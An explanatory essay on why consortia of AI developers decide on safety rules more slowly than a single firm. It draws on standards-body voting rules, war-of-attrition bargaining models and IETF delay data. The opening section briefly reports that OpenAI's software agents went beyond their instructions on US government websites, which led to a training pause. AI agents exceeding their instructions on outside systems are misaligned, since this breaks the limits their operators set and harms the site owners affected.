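# How the need for agreement among companies affects the speed of a safety consortium, compared with one firm deciding alone

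## What it means for a consortium, or one firm, to decide

Companies that share a risk can act jointly, through a body they set up or join, or each can decide alone. The choice affects how soon companies act and how many of them do. In September 2026 the AI industry produced an example of each within a fortnight. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped training its latest models hours after it disclosed that its software agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It was the company's second halt in three months, the Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI did not need any other company's agreement to stop. It was also working with two rivals, Anthropic and Google, on a common standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had called for such a body in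 July, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. On 28 September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described it as a plan.

An executive can order the company's own staff to stop a training run (the long computation that produces a model) but cannot order a rival's staff to do so. Unless a law requires otherwise, a rule for all companies binds only those that agree to it. The comparison somewhat overstates the single firm's advantage in speed, because a pause is temporary and easy to reverse, while a standards body is meant to last for years. The incidents also dated from the summer, so the "hours" are counted from their disclosure rather than from the first sign of trouble.

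A safety consortium is a body through which several companies, often competitors, set or carry out safety measures together. A single-firm decision is one that a company makes on its own authority. It binds only that company, unless the company controls something others need.

### Four kinds of body

Consortia differ a good deal in what they can make a member do. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is a trade association for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its members fund it through fees and govern it through representatives on its operating board. It identifies good practice, supports research and passes safety information between companies, governments and academics. None of these tasks would let it stop a member from releasing a model. A company can also choose not to join. In July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer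 outside the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

A standards committee writes technical rules that firms adopt voluntarily or because a law refers to them. Its members are mostly engineers, and many work for companies with a stake in the result. Yates and Murphy, in *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, trace how engineers around 1900 came to accept such members. Manufacturers would not follow rules they had no part in writing, but a committee full of manufacturers might write lenient ones. When an American committee on steel specifications added several steelmakers, critics dismissed its draft as a "Manufacturers' Specification". The chairman replied that the steelmakers at least came to the meetings. The American Society for Testing Materials, which grew out of that dispute, settled on a rule that producers could never outnumber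 consumers and independent experts combined. A standards committee therefore usually has to satisfy customers and outsiders as well as competitors.

A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and can check or discipline them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Hassabis took as his model for AI, does this for US brokers. The industry funds it and the government oversees it. A member agrees once, when it joins, and must then obey the organisation's rules, even rules it opposed.

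In a joint pledge, several firms sign the same text. They need no board, staff or vote. A firm that dislikes a clause can ask for a change or decline to sign, so a pledge always has the unanimous support of its signatories, but it applies only to them.

### Consensus and the voting rules

Most standards committees decide by consensus. The most widely used definition comes from the common procedural rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which define consensus as general agreement with "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). The definition also requires a process that tries to take in every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards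 bodies, and companies take part through the experts and positions that those bodies send.

The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests count as important. If an important interest objects and maintains its objection through minuted meetings, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but need not succeed. Sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though the objector can appeal.

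The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group that writes many of the internet's technical rules, works by "rough consensus". It has participants but no formal members, so it has no list of voters to count. Its older procedural text, which Nottingham and Resnick (2026) quote in *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups*, says that 51% of a group is not rough consensus and 99% is more than enough, and leaves the judgement to the chair. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, argues that percentages are the wrong measure. On his account, the chair should find rough consensus when the group has considered every technical objection and has either accommodated it or given a reasoned answer. If a hundred people favour a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until somebody answers that objection. If one participant recruits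 a hundred colleagues to repeat an objection that the group has already answered, the chair may go ahead despite them.

Two other rules depend only on the number of votes. Under a unanimity rule, every member must agree, so each holds a veto. Under a supermajority rule, some fraction above half is enough, for example two thirds. The Open Group, an industry consortium, describes a rule between these two in *Overcoming Challenges*. When it can't reach full agreement, it may use "unanimity minus two", under which a proposal passes with up to two members against. That means four votes in a group of six, the same as under a two-thirds rule, but 28 in a group of thirty, where a two-thirds rule would require 20.

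At ISO and IEC, committees seek consensus while they draft, and then the national bodies vote. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

Suppose six AI developers, each with one vote, consider a rule that every new model must spend thirty days with outside testers before release. Five support the rule, but the sixth objects that a thief could steal the models from the testers. The table shows what happens if only the sixth firm objects, and what happens if a second firm joins it.

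| Rule | Five for, one against | Four for, two against |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails |
| Unanimity minus two | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds supermajority | Passes (83% for) | Passes (67% for) |
| ISO/IEC ballot | Passes (17% against) | Fails (33% against) |
| ISO/IEC consensus | Can pass after a good-faith attempt to resolve the objection | The same, though the chair will find it harder to call the opposition unimportant |
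| IETF rough consensus | Fails until the group has dealt with the risk of theft | The same; the second vote adds nothing without a new argument |

The rules also differ in whether an objector must give a reason. Under unanimity, the sixth firm can block the proposal without giving one, perhaps to hold out for better terms, a tactic that economists model as a war of attrition. In the ISO/IEC ballot, a "no" vote counts only if it comes with a technical reason. If one of two objectors gives none, the tally becomes four to one and the draft passes. Rough consensus goes furthest, because one firm's objection can hold up the other five only if it is sound. This relies heavily on the chair, who needs enough technical judgement to tell whether an objection is sound and enough standing for the losing side to accept the decision.

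### Where the time goes

The time a joint decision takes has four parts: convening, agreeing, internal approval by each firm, and putting the decision into practice.

Convening means bringing the right people together with a mandate. A company that already employs a safety team can skip this step. If a subject has no ISO or IEC committee, national bodies first get 12 weeks to reply to a proposal for one. ISO (2026) told its committees in a letter that, under the rules in force from 5 October 2026, a new committee must hold its first meeting within six months. The rules therefore allow almost nine months to pass before the experts meet.

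Agreeing covers drafting, arguing and voting. The ISO/IEC procedure imposes a minimum time for this even when nobody objects. By default, the ballot on whether to start a project lasts 12 weeks, the comment round on a draft 8, the main vote 12 and the final vote 6. That makes 38 weeks of waiting for replies, in addition to the time spent drafting and answering comments. A committee can reduce the total to 20 weeks if it shortens the first ballot, omits the comment round and wins the main vote with no technical changes. A project lapses if it has not reached its final vote within 36 months, unless it obtains a single extension of up to 12 months.

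Internal approval is needed because the representatives at a meeting can rarely commit their employers. They take the draft back to lawyers, product managers and perhaps a board. ISO/IEC ask national bodies not to raise substantial comments for the first time at a meeting, since the other delegations then have no chance to hold "the necessary consultations at home". Firms can review a draft at the same time, but where all must agree, they have to wait for the slowest. If each of six firms independently has a 90% chance of finishing its review within a month, the chance that all six finish in time is only 53%. Every substantial redraft may start the reviews again. A company deciding alone must also satisfy its own lawyers and board, but it does so only once and doesn't have to wait for other firms' reviews.

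Carrying out a decision can be the shortest part of the process or the longest. A company can halt a computation almost at once. A new testing regime needs laboratories, staff and contracts, whether a consortium or one firm decides on it. Firms must still adopt a voluntary standard after it is published.

### First decision and industry coverage

Speed can mean the time until a company or committee first commits itself to a safety measure, or the time until most of the industry applies it. A single firm will nearly always commit sooner than a consortium. Whether most of the industry applies the measure sooner depends on what the other firms do.

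If one of six equal-sized firms adopts a safeguard in the first week and one rival copies it each year, four of the six have it after three years. A committee that starts on the same day needs two years to agree, and all six members comply six months later. The single firm decides two years earlier, but the committee gets the safeguard into most of the industry half a year sooner. If rivals instead copy the first firm at three-month intervals, four of the six have the safeguard after nine months, so the first decision and majority adoption both come sooner than with the committee. Rivals can follow a leader without a joint decision, but they need to see some advantage in doing so. A firm can press others to follow if it controls something they need, as a browser maker does when it decides which websites' security certificates to accept.

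A committee can also reach a first decision long before that decision covers every company. Yates and Murphy mention a case from before modern standards committees existed. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a forerunner of the engineering societies, investigated the boiler explosions that were destroying riverboats. It published boiler standards in 1836, but they remained voluntary until they became law in 1852.

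Speed matters more for safety rules when the hazard is changing, because a rule that took years to agree may fit the danger as it was when work began. ISO/IEC rules address a commercial version of this problem. If a standard is likely to arrive so late that the market will have turned to something else, the committee must cancel the project or turn it into another kind of document. Frontier AI models also change while a rule is being written. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. An ISO project that used its full 36 months would last three times as long as that window, and a test designed around the models of the first year could miss what models can do by the fourth.

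A quick rule can also fit badly. ISO/IEC insist on enough time before the final vote to work through serious technical disagreements, because they expect that firms will not widely use a standard adopted without this step. In Resnick's experience, majority votes leave real flaws in the text and send people into opposing camps for the next dispute. If the six AI developers adopted their thirty-day rule by five votes to one in the first month, without answering the sixth firm's objection, the rule would be on time, but it would put copies of every company's newest model in the hands of testers whose security nobody had examined.

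## Why firms with different interests hold out

Even when its members agree about everything, a committee has to wait for the slowest internal review. Suppose the six AI developers have settled on a text, and their reviews start on the same day and average two weeks. Assume that the reviews are independent, and that an unfinished review is as likely to end tomorrow as it was on its first day (the exponential distribution). The average wait for the last of n approvals is then

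m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n),

where m is the average length of one review. While all six reviews are open, any of them can finish first, so the first approval takes only a sixth of m on average. The next takes a fifth of m, because five reviews remain, and the last takes a whole m. For six firms the bracket comes to 2.45, so the committee waits about 4.9 weeks where a firm deciding alone would wait two.

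The delay grows slowly as members join. Twelve firms would need 6.2 weeks and thirty would need 8. Redrafts add more, since three rounds of review among six firms take almost 15 weeks. The exponential assumption is somewhat pessimistic, because real reviews have a minimum length, which brings the slowest closer to the average. If each review takes one fixed week plus a variable part that averages another week, the six firms need about three and a half weeks. On any of these assumptions, the delay is weeks or a few months, while an ISO project may run for three years.

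### The war of attrition

Delays of years usually involve firms that want different things. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a survey of how industries settle on compatible designs, lists several reasons a firm may favour one standard over another. The firm may have customers whose equipment would be expensive to change, a head start in building one of the designs, or patents it hopes to license. Safety rules produce similar preferences. A developer that has already built a testing laboratory will favour a rule that requires the tests it runs there.

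*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) was the first paper to model a standards committee as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede even though waiting reduces its own payoff. In a simple version, two firms each have their own proposal and can neither pay each other nor compromise. When one concedes, both adopt the remaining proposal. The winner gets a and the loser gets b, where a is larger than b and both are larger than zero, the value of having no standard. Both firms discount the future at a rate r.

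A firm that concedes now gets b. If it waits a little longer, it loses interest on b at the rate rb, but the rival may concede in the meantime, which would be worth an extra a − b. Call the rate at which the rival concedes λ. If waiting paid better than conceding, neither firm would ever concede. If it paid worse, both would concede at once, and then either could win by holding out a moment longer. When both firms behave alike, the two sides must therefore balance:

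λ(a − b) = rb, so λ = rb/(a − b).

Since either firm may be the first to concede, concessions arrive at twice this rate, and the average delay is

1/(2λ) = (a − b)/(2rb).

The table works this out for a = 10 and a discount rate of 10% a year.

| Loser's payoff (b) | Rate at which each firm concedes | Average delay | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff from tossing a coin at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
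| 8 | 0.4 a year | 1.25 years | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.1 a year | 5 years | 5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.011 a year | 45 years | 1 | 5.5 |

Each firm's expected payoff is only b, because it would get b by conceding on the first day and is indifferent between conceding and holding out. With b = 8, an immediate agreement would give the two firms an average of 9 each. Delay lowers that average to 8, which cancels the expected benefit of winning.

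More impatient firms settle sooner, but their expected payoff stays the same. If both firms discounted at 20% a year, they would settle in half the time and still expect a payoff of b. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, find the same result in a version where each firm privately knows how good its own proposal is.

Delay depends on how much a firm gains by winning relative to what it would get by losing. The delays in the table are not forecasts, because nobody can observe a and b directly. The calculation also assumes that the firms are equals. If everyone expects one firm never to concede, the other does best to concede at once, and there is no delay. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM in computing and AT&T in American telecommunications may once have held that position. Deadlock is more likely in an industry with several companies of similar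 strength.

Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, study a standard-setting case with more than two firms in which every firm keeps losing money until the industry has a standard, even after giving up on its own proposal. In this case, when a firm concedes does not depend on how many other firms must also concede or on what those firms do. A larger committee can still take longer, because more firms have to concede before one proposal is left.

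### Committees and leaders

A firm that is tired of bargaining can act alone and hope that others copy it. Farrell and Saloner compare this kind of market leadership with a committee. In the market version, the firms don't talk, and each can commit irrevocably to a design. They coordinate if one commits first and the other follows, but not if both commit to different designs at the same moment. In the committee version, they negotiate before anyone commits, which makes a split less likely but lets each firm hold out. The committee is slower but achieves coordination more often. In their model it also does better overall, even after they allow for the value of speed.

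The committee does better in that comparison because an irrevocable split is so damaging. This does not show that holding out is a good way to choose. Farrell and Simcoe point out that an immediate random choice would do better than the committee when the firms are in symmetrical positions, and the last column of the table shows by how much. But a random choice takes no account of quality, so a firm that believes its proposal is the better one has reason to refuse it.

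Farrell and Saloner also consider a mixture, in which firms negotiate but any of them may act alone at any time. In their model, the option to act alone improves the committee's performance, because a firm can end a deadlock by committing itself, and its rival then does better to follow than to split the market. The more coordination matters relative to the conflict between firms, the more the mixture resembles an ordinary committee. In their survey, Farrell and Simcoe see similar reasoning in the IETF's motto of "rough consensus and running code", which encourages firms to build and experiment before the committee has resolved every issue.

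Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, is more cautious about such mixtures. A firm may sell its own design early to pressure the committee, and if several do this, incompatible products reach the market. He also argues that a committee that includes the whole industry has the best chance of producing a single standard, but delegates of competing firms can stall its work. Smaller rival groups tend to decide faster, partly because each fears that the other will finish first. The DVD came out of a merger between two such groups, one led by Philips, Sony and 3M and the other by Toshiba and Time Warner. The merged consortium produced a single format, but disagreements over the specification delayed the products.

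A smaller group can agree on a safety rule faster, but the rule then covers fewer firms. Five AI developers could agree on outside testing sooner if they left out a sixth that objects to it. If the sixth is also the least careful, the rule won't cover the firm that most needs it. Similarly, a developer that begins outside testing on its own can settle an argument about which test to use among rivals that want a common test, but this doesn't resolve the objection of a rival that would rather not test.

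### Useful delay and waste

Proposals can improve while a committee argues, so some delay may be worthwhile. Simcoe (2010) models this in *Standard Setting Committees*. Each committee member sponsors a design. Taking part in each round uses up some of the members' resources, but any member may improve on its previous design. The member with the best design then offers it to the others, perhaps with a concession. If all accept, the committee adopts it. Otherwise the members go on to another round. They therefore have to decide how good a design must be before they stop searching.

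In Simcoe's model, the committee stops at the right point if no firm gains privately from having its own design chosen, or if the winner can compensate the losers without waste, as it could with cash. Delay becomes excessive when winning brings a private benefit and concessions are wasteful. A losing firm then wants to continue because its own design may win the next round, and the winner is unwilling to concede enough to make up for that lost chance. Real committees allow some concessions, such as technical compromises and generous patent licences, but rarely cash payments, partly because of worries about competition law.

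A simplified version with two firms and no concessions gives a rough idea of the size of the delay. In each round, a new test protocol appears with a quality anywhere between 0 and 1, equally likely to come from either firm. Adopting it is worth its quality to each firm, and each extra round of waiting reduces the value of any agreement by a tenth. If neither firm cares whose protocol wins, both accept the first one with a quality of at least 0.63, which takes 2.7 rounds on average. This delay is useful, since a single owner of both firms would wait for the same quality.

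Now suppose that the winning firm gains an extra 0.4 because it has already built the software that its protocol needs. A single owner would stop slightly sooner, once quality reaches 0.58, after 2.4 rounds on average, because waiting would also postpone the extra gain. But the two firms stop only once quality reaches 0.75, after 3.9 rounds on average, because whichever firm is losing prefers to try again. The average quality of their protocol rises from 0.79 to 0.87, but the delay leaves their combined payoff about 5% lower than it could have been. If the winner could pass half of its extra gain to the loser, the two firms would have the same interest and would stop at 0.58.

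The length of a committee's delay is therefore not enough to judge it by. Simcoe also doubts that conflict reliably produces better standards. If firms compromise by adding each other's favourite features to the design, a long argument may produce a clumsy text. His data from the IETF, where decisions slowed as the internet became commercial, fit the model's main prediction about conflict and delay.

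### Compatibility standards and safety rules

These models mostly describe compatibility standards, such as the size of a plug or the format of a message. A firm gains something even if its proposal loses, because its products will work with everyone else's. Farrell and Simcoe explicitly assume that both firms prefer either proposal to having no standard. But standards bodies do more than set compatibility standards. According to Farrell and Simcoe's later survey, about 43% of the entries in the 2006 catalogue of American National Standards dealt with compatibility, and much of the rest dealt with performance measurement and safety.

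A safety rule may leave a firm worse off than no rule, in which case b is negative in the model. Thirty days of outside testing, for example, would cost every developer a month of sales on each new AI model, and a firm that was about to overtake its rivals might lose much more. A firm that is better off without the rule never concedes, because it loses nothing by waiting. When losing is only slightly better than having no rule, the average delay is 45 years, as the last row of the table shows.

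If both firms would rather have no rule than the other's rule, neither proposal passes. If only one has this preference and the other knows it, the other does best to concede immediately, so they agree quickly on the terms of the firm that needed an agreement less. A firm that dislikes every version of the rule, including its own, will block them all if it has a veto. The others must then offer it something else it wants or go ahead without it.

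Safety rules are also harder to enforce than compatibility standards, which, as Simcoe notes, largely enforce themselves because a firm that departs from them loses access to everyone else's products and users. He contrasts these standards with agreements over a shared resource such as a fishery, where members have to monitor one another. A thirty-day testing rule is more like the fishery agreement, because a developer that secretly skips the tests can release its model a month early and still benefit from whatever trust the rule has created. So the six firms would have to agree on the test, who inspects them, and what happens to a firm that cheats, and any firm could hold out over any of these. Estimates of delay based on internet standards may therefore be too low for safety rules.

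Some safety measures resemble compatibility standards. If several developers report accidents to one another, all benefit from a common form and severity scale, and most would rather use a rival's form than have no common one. A committee should be able to agree on these much sooner than on a rule that delays one company's product.

### Free riding and hidden costs

A firm may hold out against a rule that it wants others to follow. Suppose a safeguard costs each of the six developers 10, and each firm that adopts it reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 3 to each of the six. No firm will act alone, since it would pay 10 and get back 3. If all six adopt it, each gains 18 and pays 10, for a net gain of 8. But if five adopt it and the sixth stays out, the sixth gains 15 and pays nothing.

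A rule that takes effect only if everyone signs can remove this temptation. The sixth firm then has to choose between 8 and zero, so it signs. This advantage of requiring unanimity depends on the sixth firm believing that the others would otherwise give up. They might not, because five firms acting together would still be 5 ahead each, and four would be 2 ahead each. If only three were left, each would lose by continuing. Two firms can therefore stay out without ending the agreement, and each of the six has a reason to wait and hope to be one of the two. A compatibility standard creates no such temptation, because an outsider's products would not work with the members' products.

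Firms also free ride on the committee's work. Meetings, travel and staff cost money, and anyone can use the published standard. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium-sized or large company that only uses standards spends about $50,000 a year on each organisation it joins. Companies with little at stake tend not to take part, so those with a strong interest in one outcome are overrepresented. These firms have the largest difference in payoff between winning and losing the war of attrition, and they hold out longest.

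Bargaining is harder still when each firm knows things about itself that the others don't. The sixth developer may claim that outside testing would cost it $50 million a year. If that is true, the other five might exempt some of its models or share the cost. But a firm that could comply for $5 million has the same reason to claim $50 million. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe this problem in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), available on Econlib. Every party conceals its real preferences to get a larger share of the gain from agreeing. Afterwards, all of them can see that they would have done better to agree without the bargaining.

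Waiting can separate true claims of harm from false ones, because a firm that would lose little from the rule has less reason to put up with a long delay. *Standards development strategies under incomplete information* (David and Monroe, 1994) applies this idea to the long intervals between a committee receiving a task and publishing a standard. In the model, each firm keeps private what it would get if it walked away, and the others learn this only by seeing how long it holds out. For safety rules, there is sometimes a quicker way to check. An independent engineer could estimate what thirty days of testing would cost the sixth firm, if that firm opened its books.

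### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of the same book, explains why firms may accept unanimity even if it gives every member a reason to be stubborn. Buchanan and Tullock were writing about citizens who choose a constitution, but their argument also applies to companies that draw up a consortium's rules. Each member faces two burdens. One is the time and effort of reaching decisions, which rises with the number of members who must agree. The other is the harm from decisions the group takes against the member's wishes, which falls as that number rises and reaches zero under unanimity. The best rule for the member is the one that makes the two burdens together as small as possible.

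Buchanan and Tullock expect the time and effort needed to reach a decision to rise steeply close to unanimity. When a majority is enough, a member who asks for too much can be replaced by somebody from the minority. When everyone must agree, the group needs every member's consent, and the most stubborn members gain the most. Their example is a rule in some American towns that lets the owners of a fifth of the nearby properties block an exception to the zoning plan. A landowner who wants an exception needs the consent of 80% of the neighbours, which is far easier to get than unanimous consent because no single neighbour can hold out for payment.

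Even when no firm is stubborn, the last approvals take the longest. The review times from the start of this section give the following averages for six firms.

| Approvals required | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait in weeks | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Getting approval from four of six firms takes about as long as one firm's own review. Waiting for the sixth approval adds two weeks by itself. A firm should insist on unanimity only if its veto is worth more to it than that delay plus the time the other firms will spend holding out.

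For some subjects, a veto is worth the delay. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to demand something close to unanimity where a group could take away property or rights they already have, and to accept less for ordinary public services. A developer might let four rivals choose the format of an accident report, but it is much less likely to let them decide whether it may release its next model. Firms will therefore want the slowest voting rule for the safety rules that would restrict them most. Letting one person decide for all the members is fastest, but Buchanan and Tullock observe that nobody who expects to disagree with that person on something important will agree to it.

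Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, also from the book, states that a rational member would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. The trade-off is somewhat milder for a consortium than for a state. Buchanan and Tullock assume that citizens cannot easily leave, whereas a company can usually resign from a voluntary body, so being outvoted can't harm it more than resigning would. For the same reason, the majority cannot impose much on a member that is ready to leave.

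They also expect agreement to take more time and effort as the number of people who must consent grows, probably at an increasing rate. Simcoe's model is less clear about the effect of size. In a large committee, each firm has only a small chance that its own design will win, so it gains less by holding out for another round, and the delay moves closer to the useful amount. The first view fits disputes in which each firm demands something in return for its consent, because each added firm brings another demand to meet, while Simcoe's fits disputes in which firms compete to have their own proposals chosen.

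### When waiting is dangerous

A shared danger can make firms more willing to concede. Suppose each of two firms would gain 10 from its own rule (a = 10) and lose 2 from the other's (b = −2), counting only the effects on its sales and costs. Neither would ever accept the other's rule. Suppose the firms then learn that having no rule would cost each of them 10 in accidents and lost customers, and that either rule would prevent this. Compared with having no rule, a firm now gains 20 from its own rule and 8 from the other's. The difference is still 12, but the firms now reach agreement, after 7.5 years on average at a 10% discount rate. If the danger would cost each firm 40, they agree after about 19 months on average.

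The danger can also make the firms less patient. In Simcoe's model, patient members delay longer, so anything that makes them impatient should shorten the delay. If an accident that would wipe out the value of any agreement arrives at a rate of 0.3 a year, or roughly a one-in-four chance in any given year, the firms act as if they discounted the future at 40% instead of 10%. The average delay then falls from 15 months to less than four when a = 10 and b = 8, and from five years to 15 months when a = 10 and b = 5.

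Faster agreement may still come too late. The chance that the accident happens before either firm concedes is 9% in the first of these cases and 27% in the second. If the firms had kept to their original pace, the chances would have been 27% and 60%. The threat of an accident removes much of the risk of holding out, but the firms still accept the rest because each hopes the other will be frightened into conceding first.

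The argument depends on the firms agreeing about how large the danger is. If one of them thinks the others are exaggerating, its estimate of b stays low or negative, and it holds out as before. Free riding also continues, because a greater danger makes it more valuable to have rivals who take on the burden of reducing it. And the firms count only their own losses. If an accident would cause losses of 10 for the two of them and 1,000 for everybody else, they will bargain at the pace that suits a loss of 10.

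## How long committees have taken to agree

Bargaining models explain why a committee might be slow, but measuring the delay requires records of real committees. The IETF's records are unusually good because it publishes its drafts, the date of every revision and participants' e-mails debating them. Simcoe used these records to test his model of standards committees. His 2010 manuscript, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, covers the years when the internet changed from a research network into a business.

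Twenty-one people attended the IETF's first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006). The early participants were mostly academic and government researchers. People from private companies made up about half of participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001, and many of their employers had products to protect. Microsoft and AOL both sent proposals to a committee on instant messaging while competing for that market. In another committee, Cisco clashed with two start-ups over wireless access points.

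### Two years for an average standard

Simcoe collected the 3,521 drafts that participants submitted to IETF working groups (its committees) between January 1993 and December 2003. He analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once, which came from 249 groups. Of these, 1,053 became proposed standards, the first formal stage of an IETF standard. Another 553 became informational or experimental documents, which the IETF publishes but does not endorse. A further 933 expired, which happens when a draft goes six months without a revision. The other 62 were still open in June 2008, when his data end.

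He counted the days from a draft's first submission to its last revision. The average was 774 days, or a little over two years, for a proposed standard and 595 days for an informational or experimental document. Drafts that expired had lasted 487 days on average. These figures leave out the time spent setting up the working group and the time companies took to adopt the result.

| Year of first submission | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 |
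|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards (average days) | 490 | 738 | 673 | 488 | 814 | 1,002 | 703 |
| Informational and experimental documents (average days) | 221 | 426 | 558 | 652 | 652 | 692 | 514 |

Both kinds of document took longer as the period went on, with Simcoe's trend lines rising by 49 days a year for standards and 31 days a year for the other documents. The rise was uneven, and standards submitted in 1998 took less time than the other documents of that year. A former member of the IETF's steering group suggested to Simcoe that some of these standards were urgent because large network operators needed them in order to expand, or that the IETF had put web protocols on a fast track. Either explanation would fit the view that members hurry when delay hurts them.

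### Telling conflict from complexity

Standard setting could have slowed for reasons other than commercial rivalry, such as more complicated technology or too many drafts for reviewers to read. To separate these causes, Simcoe needed a measure of commercial interest and a set of documents that nobody had much reason to dispute.

For the measure, he used the working groups' mailing lists, which held more than 690,000 messages. For each draft, he took the e-mail domains (the part of an address after the @) that appeared on the receiving group's list in the year before submission. He calculated what percentage of them belonged to commercial organisations, mainly those ending in .com or .net. He excluded spam and addresses from services such as Yahoo and Hotmail, which don't identify a person's employer. The result, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio", averaged 73% and rose by about 30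 percentage points between 1993 and 2003.

The ratio is only an indirect measure of conflict, since a committee full of companies may still agree. Simcoe reasons that more companies take part when the work is close to a product, and that the choice of standard then matters more to each of them.

The informational and experimental documents were the comparison group. They go through the same working groups as the standards, under the same chairs, and the same steering group approves them. One lists problems caused by vendors who don't follow a protocol, and another suggests changes to the way the internet handles congestion so that people can experiment with them. A company has little reason to block a document that nobody has to follow. So if commercial groups are slow because their members are fighting over the outcome, only standards should take longer in those groups, whereas difficult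 technology or overworked chairs should delay both kinds of document.

In simplified form, Simcoe estimated this equation:

days = αS + βC + τ(S × C) + other factors

C is the group's commercial share in percentage points, and S is 1 for a standard and 0 for any other document. Each extra point of commercial share adds β days to an informational or experimental document and β + τ days to a standard. The difference, τ, is his estimate of the effect of conflict. The other factors include the length of the draft, the number of drafts before the group, the traffic on its mailing list, the technical area and the year.

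In the main version, β is −3.3 and τ is 7.8. If two groups are alike except that one has a commercial share of 60% and the other 90%, the equation predicts that the second will need 135 days more for a standard and 99 days less for any other document. The gap between the two kinds of document is therefore 234 days wider in the second group. This is the basis for Simcoe's main result, that the commercialisation of the internet added about eight months to the time needed for a typical standard. The 95% confidence interval runs from about four months to eleven.

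More than two fifths of the eight months comes from the commercial groups finishing their other documents sooner. Whether to count that part depends on why they finished sooner. If companies have more staff to write drafts, or are in more of a hurry, their standards should have sped up too, and conflict cancelled the gain. If the reason applies only to informational documents, the delay to standards was closer to four or five months. Simcoe's other versions of the analysis help with this question. The table gives the change in days for each extra point of commercial share.

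| Version | Standards | Other documents | Difference (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published documents | +4.5 | −3.3 | 7.8 |
| Similar documents only | +5.5 | −1.3 | 6.8 |
| Documents from the same working group | +6.1 | +0.7 | 5.4 |
| Corrected for drafts that changed track | +5.9 | −6.4 | 12.3 |
| Standards only, with no comparison | +4.2 | | |

In the second version, Simcoe left out documents whose characteristics made them unusually likely to be of one kind. In the third, he compared only documents from the same group, which removes the effect of anything about a group that stays constant over the years, such as the difficulty of its subject. The estimates of τ vary a good deal, but the change for standards stays between 4 and 6 days per point, or four to six months over a rise of 30 points.

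Simcoe reports the effect in days and months, but his trend line allows a rough estimate of its share of the slowdown. The line rises by 490 days over ten years. The main estimate of 234 days is a little under half of that, and the estimate of 126 days, made without a comparison, is about a quarter. Other causes, such as longer queues and harder technology, would then account for between a half and three quarters of the slowdown. The other documents also slowed down, by 31 days a year, which likewise suggests that other causes contributed.

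### What the comparison cannot rule out

Authors may have moved their most disputed drafts off the standards track. One draft on looking up names in small networks went through 48 revisions as a candidate standard before the IETF published it as an informational document. Such cases would make the comparison group look slower than it should and hide part of the effect. Simcoe corrected for this by using the wording of each draft's first version. IETF standards mark requirements with capitalized words such as "MUST" and "SHALL", so a draft whose first version is full of them was probably meant to be a standard. The corrected estimate, 12.3 days a point, is higher than the main one but much less precise, and the difference between them is not statistically significant.

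Comparing standards with informational documents rules out slow chairs and long queues as causes of delay more convincingly than it rules out complexity that affects only standards. An informational document can describe a difficult technology loosely, while a standard has to specify it exactly enough for strangers to build compatible products. If commercial groups tend to work on subjects where exactness is especially hard, their standards will be slower than their other documents even if no company is holding out. Comparing documents from the same group removes some of this problem, but the group's subject can also become more demanding during the years when companies are joining.

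Simcoe's main estimates also leave out expired drafts, which IETF participants told him were often failed standards. He added these drafts in a separate model that estimates which track each was probably on. In that model, the relationship between commercial share and delay still differed clearly between standards and other documents.

These findings don't show how much of the delay was wasted. In earlier drafts of the paper, Simcoe found that standards that took longer also collected more citations, which was not true of the other documents. This could mean that long arguments produced better standards, or equally that people argue longer over standards that matter more.

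### Size, subject and membership

In a 2006 chapter on the same organisation, Simcoe examines how a committee's size, scope and composition relate to the time it needs to reach consensus. He calls it a preliminary look, and his main finding is that the slowdown coincided with commercialisation. This is weak evidence that commercialisation caused the slowdown, because much else changed in the same years. The number of active working groups more than doubled between 1993 and 2003, and the number of drafts submitted each year rose fivefold. The later article provides stronger evidence because it holds a group's workload and e-mail traffic constant. Composition still matters after these adjustments, so commercial groups were not slow merely because they were busy. The article does not isolate the effect of adding one more member.

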